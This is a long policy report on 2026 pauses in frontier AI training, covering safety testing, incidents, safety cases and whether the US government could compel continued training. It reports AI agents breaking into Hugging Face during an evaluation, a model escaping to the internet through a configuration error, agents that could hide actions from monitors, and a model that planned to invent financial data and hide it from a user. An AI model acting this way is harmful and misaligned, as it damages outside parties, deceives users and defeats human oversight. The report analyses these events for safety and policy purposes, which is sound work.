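A developer can test a checkpoint while the run continues, but someone has to wait for the result if it is to affect the run. In August OpenAI studied model behaviour in smaller training runs before it allowed its largest one to proceed. OpenAI also required an alignment test before wider internal use of Astra, a model it released in September, to check whether the model acts as its developers intend and stays under human control.

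Tests can miss faults that appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused employees' access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access.

A good test can also stop being informative. Astra scored 100 per cent on an existing test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but its training data might have contained answers. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recent flaws, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company also set traps in tasks from the evaluation involved in the July attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did.

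As with the shuttle's early flights, a perfect test record doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaves in 3 per cent of attempts still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 tests in a row. Ruling out rarer failures takes more tests, and some tasks take the model hours.

In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a security exercise that the model can solve only by breaking the rules.

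### Investigating incidents

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation, and moved to contain them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the agents had also compromised four other services. An independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

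Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its publicly available models would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had adequate protection but had not applied it to this part of its research. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research later found more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

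Finding out why a model misbehaved can take longer than making it safe to restart. Anthropic's investigators rerun the model many times with small changes to its surroundings, and inspect its internal activity for evidence of what it had concluded. On 31 August, a month after reporting its incidents, Anthropic still did not know whether its models had knowingly ignored signs that they were on the real internet, but most of its RL training had already resumed. A company may therefore have to decide whether to restart before it understands the cause and, if it does restart, rely on better containment in the meantime.

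Investigations of harmless incidents can help too. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour in training or testing. In one case, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* says an incident can qualify for such a report without causing harm. The six cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because OpenAI did not compare them with the number of tasks its models had attempted.

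US government agencies issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents that October. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they recommend confirming that containment works before agents resume, and notifying the government.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use or next step. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Applying it to AI training is newer, though *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a model is safe enough to develop, as well as to release.

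A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't cause serious harm outside the company. To support this, the developer could try to show that the model rarely attempts anything harmful, that the sandbox would contain it and that monitors would stop it if it got out. Each claim needs its own evidence. The developer also has to show that the protections don't share a weakness, since a model skilled enough to defeat the sandbox may also be able to defeat the monitors.

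OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models develop new and unexpected abilities as they improve, making the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines ask developers to have both people and AI agents review training data, and to keep records of agents' activity that no one can alter. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, since good behaviour in a test proves little if the model knows it is being tested. They should set limits beyond which work stops, keep someone on call, and have a system that pauses a run automatically.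 The guidelines cover only RL, and a developer could write all these documents without doing the work behind them well. By November OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

### The stops of 2026

Most stops covered only part of a company's work.

| 2026 | Company | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to RL environments | About a month |
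| July–August | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Longer than two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| From September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still cited as held back on 18 November |

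Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks because of both the incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. During the pause, engineers strengthened the sandboxes, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring. Safety research also needs models to be running, and OpenAI gave that research priority in the move to the new environments.

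OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and restarted its largest run ten days later, once the new requirements were in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Anthropic's pause followed three incidents that it disclosed on 30 July and another that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In mid-August Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed more limited pauses. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and shut down higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes the company as saying it needed time to deploy live monitoring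 and harden its sandboxes. Some environments were still waiting for manual review.

Anthropic had already moved many people to safety work that spring. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, researchers left pretraining and RL for a time, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. But the effort had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had happened.

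OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company contained the incident, then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found software flaws that nobody had known were security risks. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers had corrected the code in February but had not released a new version. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

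The pause on training has ended, but in November OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back. On 28 September, Reuters reported, based on a Wall Street Journal story, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The original Astra had done far better than its predecessor on that measure, so a developer still has to test each new version even if the previous one did well.

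Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, which have reason to present their pauses as thorough. Still, the companies admit to problems, including faulty tasks, gaps in monitoring and software flaws that they found only after stopping.

### Shorter tests and long weeks

The clearest evidence of shortened testing predates the pauses. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had shortened safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

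In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Former employees also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested a late checkpoint instead of the version it released. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its testing faster, that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the checkpoints were basically identical to the final models.

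Both sides could be partly right. A computer can finish in an hour a set of questions that once took people a week, but it can't speed up the work of a tester who has to think of something nobody has tried. The trend may also have turned, since OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its new requirements were slowing the pace of releases.

Reports of long hours are mostly anecdotal. In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on Gemini that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity. In June, Wired reported that many OpenAI employees were working 80 hours a week and that the company was largely closing for a week to let them recover. In October, The Wall Street Journal described weeks of 80 to 100 hours among leading researchers at several companies. None of these reports measured whether tired staff missed more faults, or separated the people who check models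 from those who build them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Every check described here depends on someone being willing to report bad news. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" after finding they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

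Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job, and that it gave him no details and did not tell him in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he thought the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

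ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that its investigation had found more than the researchers' letter disclosed. It also said it was completing contracts to place outside safety assessors within the company, as the three researchers had urged.

Without the evidence from that investigation, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage reporting, because employees who don't know which conversation broke the rules may avoid talking to outside investigators at all. The three researchers feared this was already happening.

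David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned the same month and argued that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi quotes Robinson's view that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture, and agrees with it. Thezvi also thinks Anthropic takes more trouble over its safety culture than OpenAI does, though still not enough. These are the judgements of two critics, but Robinson knew first-hand how OpenAI prepared its safety reports.

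## Whether a government could order an AI company to keep training

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause training in 2026 and when to resume. As of early December, no government was publicly known to have ordered an AI developer to keep training. A secret order is possible, but none of the US government's known actions went as far as ordering a company to train.

| 2026 | Action | Legal force | Subject |
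|---|---|---|---|
| February | The Pentagon threatens to use the DPA against Anthropic | A threat, not carried out | How the military may use Claude |
| June | The president signs a national security memorandum on AI | Binds federal agencies | AI models that agencies use |
| June | The White House bans two Anthropic models | Binding on Anthropic | Models already finished |
| September | Six companies sign an accord with the president | Voluntary | Safety controls and audits |
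| November | The press reports talks about using the DPA against Nvidia | None, and a Pentagon official denies the talks | Who runs the company |

The only binding order issued to an AI developer restricted its models. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. The White House relied on export-control law because the United States has no AI-specific safety law.

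### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use."

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until that Friday to drop the restrictions. According to the Associated Press, officials threatened to end the contract, label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or invoke the DPA so that the military could use Claude more freely without the company's approval. The Pentagon maintained that it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore more about who should set the limits than about what the military planned to do.

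Two of the threats were hard to reconcile, because a supply-chain risk is a supplier whose products the military should avoid, while a DPA order would have implied that the military needed Claude. On the Thursday, the Pentagon's spokesman listed only the lost contract and the risk label as penalties and did not mention the DPA.

Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth applied the label, and Anthropic challenged it in court. The government never issued a DPA order, so no judge had to decide whether one would have been lawful. The dispute was also about how the military could use a model, not whether Anthropic had to keep training new ones.

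### An existing product or a new one

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), is the most detailed analysis of the threat. Rozenshtein points out that the government had already applied the act to AI. In a 2023 order, President Biden used its information-gathering power to make developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). This was a much smaller demand than telling companies what to make. Trump later repealed the order.

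Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which contains several powers. One lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', and the government uses it regularly, including for software. Using it on Claude would give the military faster access to the same product everyone else buys. Besides the power to compel contracts, Title I lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary or appropriate. The government used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War but has hardly used it since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

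The answer depends largely on whether the company already sells what the government wants. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, notes that some agencies believe the act can force a firm to accept orders for products it doesn't ordinarily make. Baker argues that Congress would have needed to write this power clearly into the law, and did not. Commerce Department rules partly support his view, because they let a firm reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

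Claude without the contract's restrictions could count as either an existing product or a new one. The government could argue that the model is unchanged and that it only wants different terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Neither argument is certain to win, though Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

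Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safety limits would look much more like ordering a new product. The government would still have one textual argument, since the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. A company could counter with the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear language from Congress before accepting that a vague law gives the executive vast power. The Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

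Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a judge in New York refused the government's request because Congress had chosen not to grant such a power. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which does grant a power to compel production. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question if courts treat a developer's training choices as editorial decisions, as some lawyers argue they should.

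### Applying the law to continued training

Rozenshtein does not discuss an order to continue or speed up training, and no court has ruled on one, so any judgment about its legality is an inference from the act's wording and the arguments about Claude.

The government's best argument would again be based on the definition of services. A developer ordered to keep training would be continuing work it already does, unlike one ordered to remove safety limits, which would have to do something it had chosen not to do. The free-speech objection would also be weaker, because an order to keep training need not dictate what the model says.

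The developer could reply that it trains models for itself and sells access to the finished product, so training is not a service to customers and the next model is a product that doesn't exist yet. This argument would fail if the company had already agreed to develop a model for the government. Such a contract could therefore expose a company to more compulsion later.

The government could also use the allocation power, which covers facilities as well as services. The president might try to assign part of a data centre to training a model for the military, as officials once assigned copper to weapons factories. But training a frontier model also requires people who know how to do it, and the DPA would not stop engineers from resigning if they thought the work was dangerous.

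If the government wanted a developer to go faster, it would probably order an earlier delivery date. Commerce Department rules forbid a firm from accepting a priority order for a date it can't meet, and require it to offer the earliest date it can meet. The developer could include time for safety tests in its estimate, and officials could dispute whether all those tests were necessary.

A deadline can stop a developer from pausing even if the order doesn't mention pauses. Suppose the government orders a model to be delivered in 180 days, and the developer needs 120 days to train it and 30 to test it. That leaves 30 spare days, enough for both of OpenAI's 2026 pauses, which lasted 14 and 11 days. A deadline of 150 days would leave none, so any pause would delay delivery or cut into testing. Lawyers would argue about the delivery date, though the important question would be how much time the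 developer had to investigate a problem.

An order never to pause training would be harder to justify than one setting a delivery date, because Title I of the DPA works through contracts and the allocation of resources and does not mention stopping. It would also be clearly open to challenge under the major questions doctrine. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had ever used the DPA to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

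Even an unlawful order could temporarily take away a company's choice to stop training. Wilfully disobeying a DPA order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects that a company would obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can take days. But after a serious security alarm, OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes before they are expected to pause. If an order forbade that pause, the court could suspend the order far too late.

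The maximum fine of $10,000 is trivial for a frontier developer, but a manager can also go to prison for up to a year. The act's liability shield is another reason to comply.

### The act's expiry date

The stopgap funding law of September 2026 kept the Defense Production Act in force, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The extension was only until 11 December, if the final law kept the date in the Senate's draft.

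The act expired on 30 September 2025, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Congress did not extend it until that November. A few sections never expire, including section 707, which contains the liability shield. If the act lapsed again, the president could not issue new Title I orders, but firms could still rely on the shield for what they had done under old ones.

Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another short extension of expiring laws as one possible outcome of the December negotiations. Congress could also narrow the president's powers under Title I. In June, Republican congressman Warren Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed limiting their use to what is "necessary" to national defence, instead of "necessary or appropriate". That would make it harder to justify ordering a company to train a better model when the existing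 one is good enough.

Although Davidson's amendment would weaken the act in some respects, it would also raise the maximum fine to $100,000 and let officials waive relevant regulations to buy critical technologies faster. Those regulations might include the rules that let firms reject certain orders, though the amendment does not name them.

### The June memorandum

The June memorandum, NSPM-11, came closer to a ban on stopping than the threat against Anthropic did, but it applied to models in use. *Trump signs NSPM-11 to rush AI into military, block China* (Stan, 2026) reports that it directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay" and bans "kill switches", which let a vendor disable a model an agency is using. It also replaced Biden's rules on AI in national security. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026)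 adds that the memorandum calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of models and data centres against foreign adversaries.

The ban has a good military reason. A commander who relies on a model during an operation can't have the company switch it off over a policy disagreement. But a company might also want to disable a model because it has found a dangerous fault, such as a flaw that lets outsiders control a model used to sort intelligence reports. Without a kill switch, the company can warn the agency and supply a repaired version, but the agency has to take the model out of service itself.

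A presidential memorandum instructs agencies, so it presumably affects vendors through their contracts with those agencies. It does not stop a developer from pausing training of its next model. But an agency that has to replace a faulty model quickly may press the developer to finish the next one.

### The Nvidia report

In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the DPA to get Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. According to a summary of the story on the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy, three unnamed people said Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, were among the officials who discussed the idea before the board brought Huang back.

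The act gives no obvious power to appoint a chief executive. One of the three, an administration official, said the government could instead have threatened to make Nvidia shift more of its production to military projects, which could have limited its profits. Such a threat can work even if it has little to do with the law's purpose, as long as the order would be expensive for the company.

A Pentagon official, also unnamed, said the conversations never happened and neither Hegseth nor Feinberg had made such a proposal. Even on the newspaper's account, it is unclear whether anyone passed the threat on to Nvidia. A person familiar with the board's thinking said its members did not see the discussions as a threat. The story is therefore weak evidence of what the government would do to an AI developer.

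Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies the act, said its text does not support using it to lock Nvidia into government contracts. He thought export controls would have put more pressure on the company. Yet Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth could get his way with Anthropic without winning in court, as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. Anthropic refused, which shows that a credible threat can fail.

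### The administration's position on slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down together, accept outside scrutiny and spend more time on safety. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Trump rejected the idea, mainly citing competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. He also called the warnings a hoax.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, suspected that established companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. But he wrote that if a company's unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he supported its decision and it needed nobody's permission. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, likewise said that companies that think their technology is unsafe can stop.

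These positions are consistent, because a government can oppose an industry-wide slowdown, whether by law or by agreement, and still leave each company free to pause. OpenAI began an 11-day pause on 20 September, days after Trump's remarks, and the government is not known to have ordered it to resume. The administration's policy might change if several leading developers stopped for months and officials believed China was catching up, but that has not happened.

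Sacks also argued that developers have a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. If the government used the DPA to order a company to keep training, the act's liability shield could weaken that incentive. Such an order would undermine one of the administration's arguments for leaving safety to the companies.

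### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of protection. Each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
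- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Nothing in the firm's summary obliges a company to keep training or gives the auditor power to halt a run. An auditor's report could still make it easier for a board to order a pause by giving directors an independent reason to act.

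Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they would introduce the internal controls. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. These deadlines push companies to do safety work sooner but do not set a date for any model.

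The accord also has the companies meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already brought such claims over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A developer that pauses alone runs little risk of such a suit but bears the whole commercial cost of the pause. A court that ruled against coordination would make a joint slowdown harder, even without ordering anyone to train.

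### Contracts, procurement bans and permits

A government can press for faster training without issuing an order by putting delivery dates for new models into a contract and charging the developer for missing them. The developer can refuse to sign, but once it has signed, a pause may cost it money. The contract could avoid this by letting the developer suspend work without a penalty for a documented safety reason.

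A company loses more by refusing a government's demands when it has competitors. By the time of Hegseth's ultimatum, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. The Pentagon could therefore replace at least some of what Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic's competitors would gain from its refusal.

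A procurement ban can cost a company more than the contract in dispute. Suppose a developer earns 200 million dollars a year from the military and 2 billion from firms that supply the military. Losing its own contract would cost it 200 million a year, but being labeled a supply-chain risk could also drive away some of those firms if they fear for their own contracts. In 2026 the government used this label in a dispute over how it could use a model, but it could threaten a company that paused training with the same penalty.

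Officials could also use permits as leverage to keep a developer training, although there is no known case of this. New data centres need a lot of electricity, and the power plants and transmission lines that supply it often need federal approval. Officials could approve projects quickly for companies that kept to an ambitious schedule and slowly for those that did not. Legal 500 describes a bipartisan Senate bill of September 2026 that would reduce this leverage by setting deadlines for environmental reviews and making it harder for later administrations to block projects that already have permits.

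The government can also offer money. In October it offered 150 million dollars under the DPA for fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. It could subsidise data centres in the same way. A developer could turn the subsidy down, but one that had built data centres expecting further payments would find it harder to displease the government by pausing training.

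## Which findings carry over to AI training

No government has publicly ordered an AI company to keep training, so the best evidence about what such an order would do comes from other hazardous industries. Some of the four mechanisms that made compelled production dangerous in those industries apply to AI better than others.

### Tired reviewers and automated monitors

The injury rates for long shifts do not carry over, because most of the injuries are minor ones like cut fingers, and staff who supervise a training run don't work with dangerous machinery, while automated monitors don't get tired.

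Fatigue also impairs judgement, which does matter in AI training. Anthropic's newest detector can end a single task by itself, but people still decide whether a flagged training environment is faulty or a whole evaluation should stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one such decision. On 27 June, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders found agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Fatigue may not have affected that decision, but tired people tend to make such decisions badly.

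Fatigue also weakens double-checking. Suppose a rested reviewer dismisses 5 per cent of real alarms and a tired one dismisses 10 per cent. If two reviewers judge each alarm independently, and either can stop the work, a rested pair misses one real alarm in 400 and a tired pair misses one in 100, which is four times as many.

A developer can avoid this more easily than a munitions works could, because it needs far fewer people on duty at night. But few people can interpret strange behaviour by a new model, and a company can't quickly hire more.

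### Repairs to software and to models

The findings on lost maintenance apply more closely, although software does not wear out as pumps do. Its faults build up because developers keep adding tasks and computers, and because each new model is better at finding weaknesses, so a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences.

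A training environment can also have a latent defect that nobody notices until a model exploits it. Before its July incidents, Anthropic had relied largely on configuring each test environment correctly and had too few other protections against mistakes, so little else restricted the models when a contractor's environment was left open to the internet.

Developers can make some repairs without stopping work, much as a plant with two pumps can fix one while the other runs. For example, they can build a stronger sandbox while work continues in the old one. Moving the work to the new sandbox may still require a pause. OpenAI kept a significant number of jobs paused until it had moved them to environments that met its stricter security rules.

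Repairing a faulty task doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. When Anthropic found bad habits in one model early, it had to discard only three days of training. If engineers find such a habit after six weeks, they may have to discard all six weeks or try to train the habit out. An order that postpones checks can therefore cause a longer delay later, as in the capability trap.

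### Normalization of deviance at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions for normalization of deviance already exist at AI companies. Competition makes safety tests look like obstacles, so people who want to delay a release have to justify the delay. Each release without a disaster makes the next one seem safer, even if the tests miss the most important faults. Safety researchers' warnings may not reach the people who decide on a release. The companies also write and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing, whose own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX for the aviation regulator.

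Those who suspect normalization at AI companies cite the departures of safety researchers, changes to company safety policies, and models that pass tests but still behave badly. They acknowledge that this evidence also fits companies that are learning from experience. They suggest checking whether each policy change followed new safety findings, which would point to learning, or a rival's progress, which would point to normalization. They have not yet done that study.

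Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Engineers could measure how much of an O-ring had burned away, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault. AI companies are also much more aware of these dangers than NASA was before Challenger. The paper treats company and government programmes as much the same, so it can't show whether a compulsory target would be worse than a commercial one.

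The events of 2026 offer some evidence of both normalization and learning. The Next Web reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test had found a way onto the open internet. Testing continued, even after the alarm of 27 June, which looks like the start of normalization. But OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work and rebuilt their defences after the summer's incidents. That is only weak evidence of learning, because NASA also stopped flying after Challenger. Anthropic's April freeze is better evidence, because it came months before the company knew that its models had harmed anyone outside it.

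The findings on targets probably apply to AI training, since AI companies already face strong production pressure. A government deadline would add to that pressure, but nobody has measured by how much.

### When the choice to stop helps

OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time before the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the main part of the attack began on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible only after an internal alert on 19 July. By then, according to The Next Web, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

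An order to keep going would probably not have changed what happened before 19 July, because OpenAI was not trying to stop. After that date, such an order could have stopped it from containing the agents and repairing its systems. A company benefits from the freedom to stop only if someone notices a danger and is willing to act on it. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

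The agents attacked during an evaluation, so OpenAI would still have been free to stop them under an order that covered only training. But if the company needed the evaluation to meet a delivery date, it would have had a reason to let the evaluation finish.

The finding that people need to be able to stop work when they suspect danger applies to AI at least as strongly as to explosives, because it is even harder to prove in advance that a model is dangerous. There is little direct evidence of how much harm an order to keep working would do by removing that choice.

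### Differences between a training run and a factory

Stopping a training run is unusually easy, and the main drawback is delay. Engineers can halt the run and later resume from a checkpoint. A halted model does nothing in the meantime, whereas a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Investigators can also rerun a model thousands of times to find out why it misbehaved, which NASA could not do with the Challenger launch.

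However, a fault in a model is present in every copy. If two separate machines each fail on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, they will fail on the same day about once in a million days. Two copies of a model doing the same task may share a fault and fail together nearly once in 1,000 days, so using one copy to check the other provides little protection.

The harm from AI training can also fall mainly on outsiders. Unlike workers in a dangerous factory, an AI company's staff face little immediate physical danger from a training run, so they have less personal reason to object or leave. Outsiders such as Hugging Face have no say in how the company conducts the run.

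There are too few large training runs to calculate a useful accident rate. As with the shuttle's early flights, even 20 runs without a disaster would be consistent with a risk as high as 14 per cent per run. A series of safe runs under an order would not show that the order was harmless.

### The hazard of using a model and of building the next

Two papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, use mathematical models to study how fast AI companies should go. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating the current AI model, called state hazard, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, called step hazard. Safety research reduces both:

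monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Adding 0.69 to safety knowledge halves the hazard. If a company stops training, step hazard disappears, but state hazard remains as long as people use the current model. A stop therefore reduces overall risk only if the safety research done during it outweighs the extra time spent with that model:

hazard saved by a month's stop = (knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − current state hazard

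Gan applies this to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. The group puts the chance of permanently losing control of AI during those 18 months at 75 per cent, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386.

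At the start of the scenario, a month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to safety knowledge, and the state hazard is only 0.002. Stopping for a month therefore saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. In the model, a 12-month stop would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent, but this is an assumption, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the group's guess about a regime of strict risk limits.

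Stopping after about month 16 increases the total risk, because the current AI model is already very dangerous and little development remains for new safety knowledge to make safer. If safety research produces nothing, slowing down can be harmful even earlier. In that case, a permanent limit on research computing that stretches the 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

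If a company were ordered to keep training, its safety research would have to be more productive to keep the hazard within the same limit. Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the hazard below about 5 per cent a month and to delay progress by no more than a year. A company could meet both limits by spending a year on safety research alone, then training at its original pace while using all its spare computing power for safety, provided that safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumed. If an order forbade any delay, the same formula would require safety research to be about 1.47 times as productive as Gan assumed, more than twice the level needed with the one-year delay, even if the company stopped serving customers to free up computing power for safety.

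Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. In surveys, AI researchers typically put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, far below the 75 per cent in Gan's model. The model is therefore better evidence of what determines the value of a stop than of how large that value is.

### Why rivals go too fast

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much safer a month's delay must make the world for a company to accept it. He models three companies competing for a commercial prize and assumes that a catastrophe caused by one would ruin all three.

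| Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | One rule for all three | A company racing two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| To offset receiving profits later | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Because it ignores its rivals' losses | none | 0.50% |
| To offset a lower chance of winning | none | 7.5% |
| Total | 0.25% | about 8.3% |

In the model, if all three companies slow down together, none falls behind, so a small gain in safety justifies a delay. A company deciding alone needs a gain 33 times as large to justify the delay. When the companies race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits them best, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

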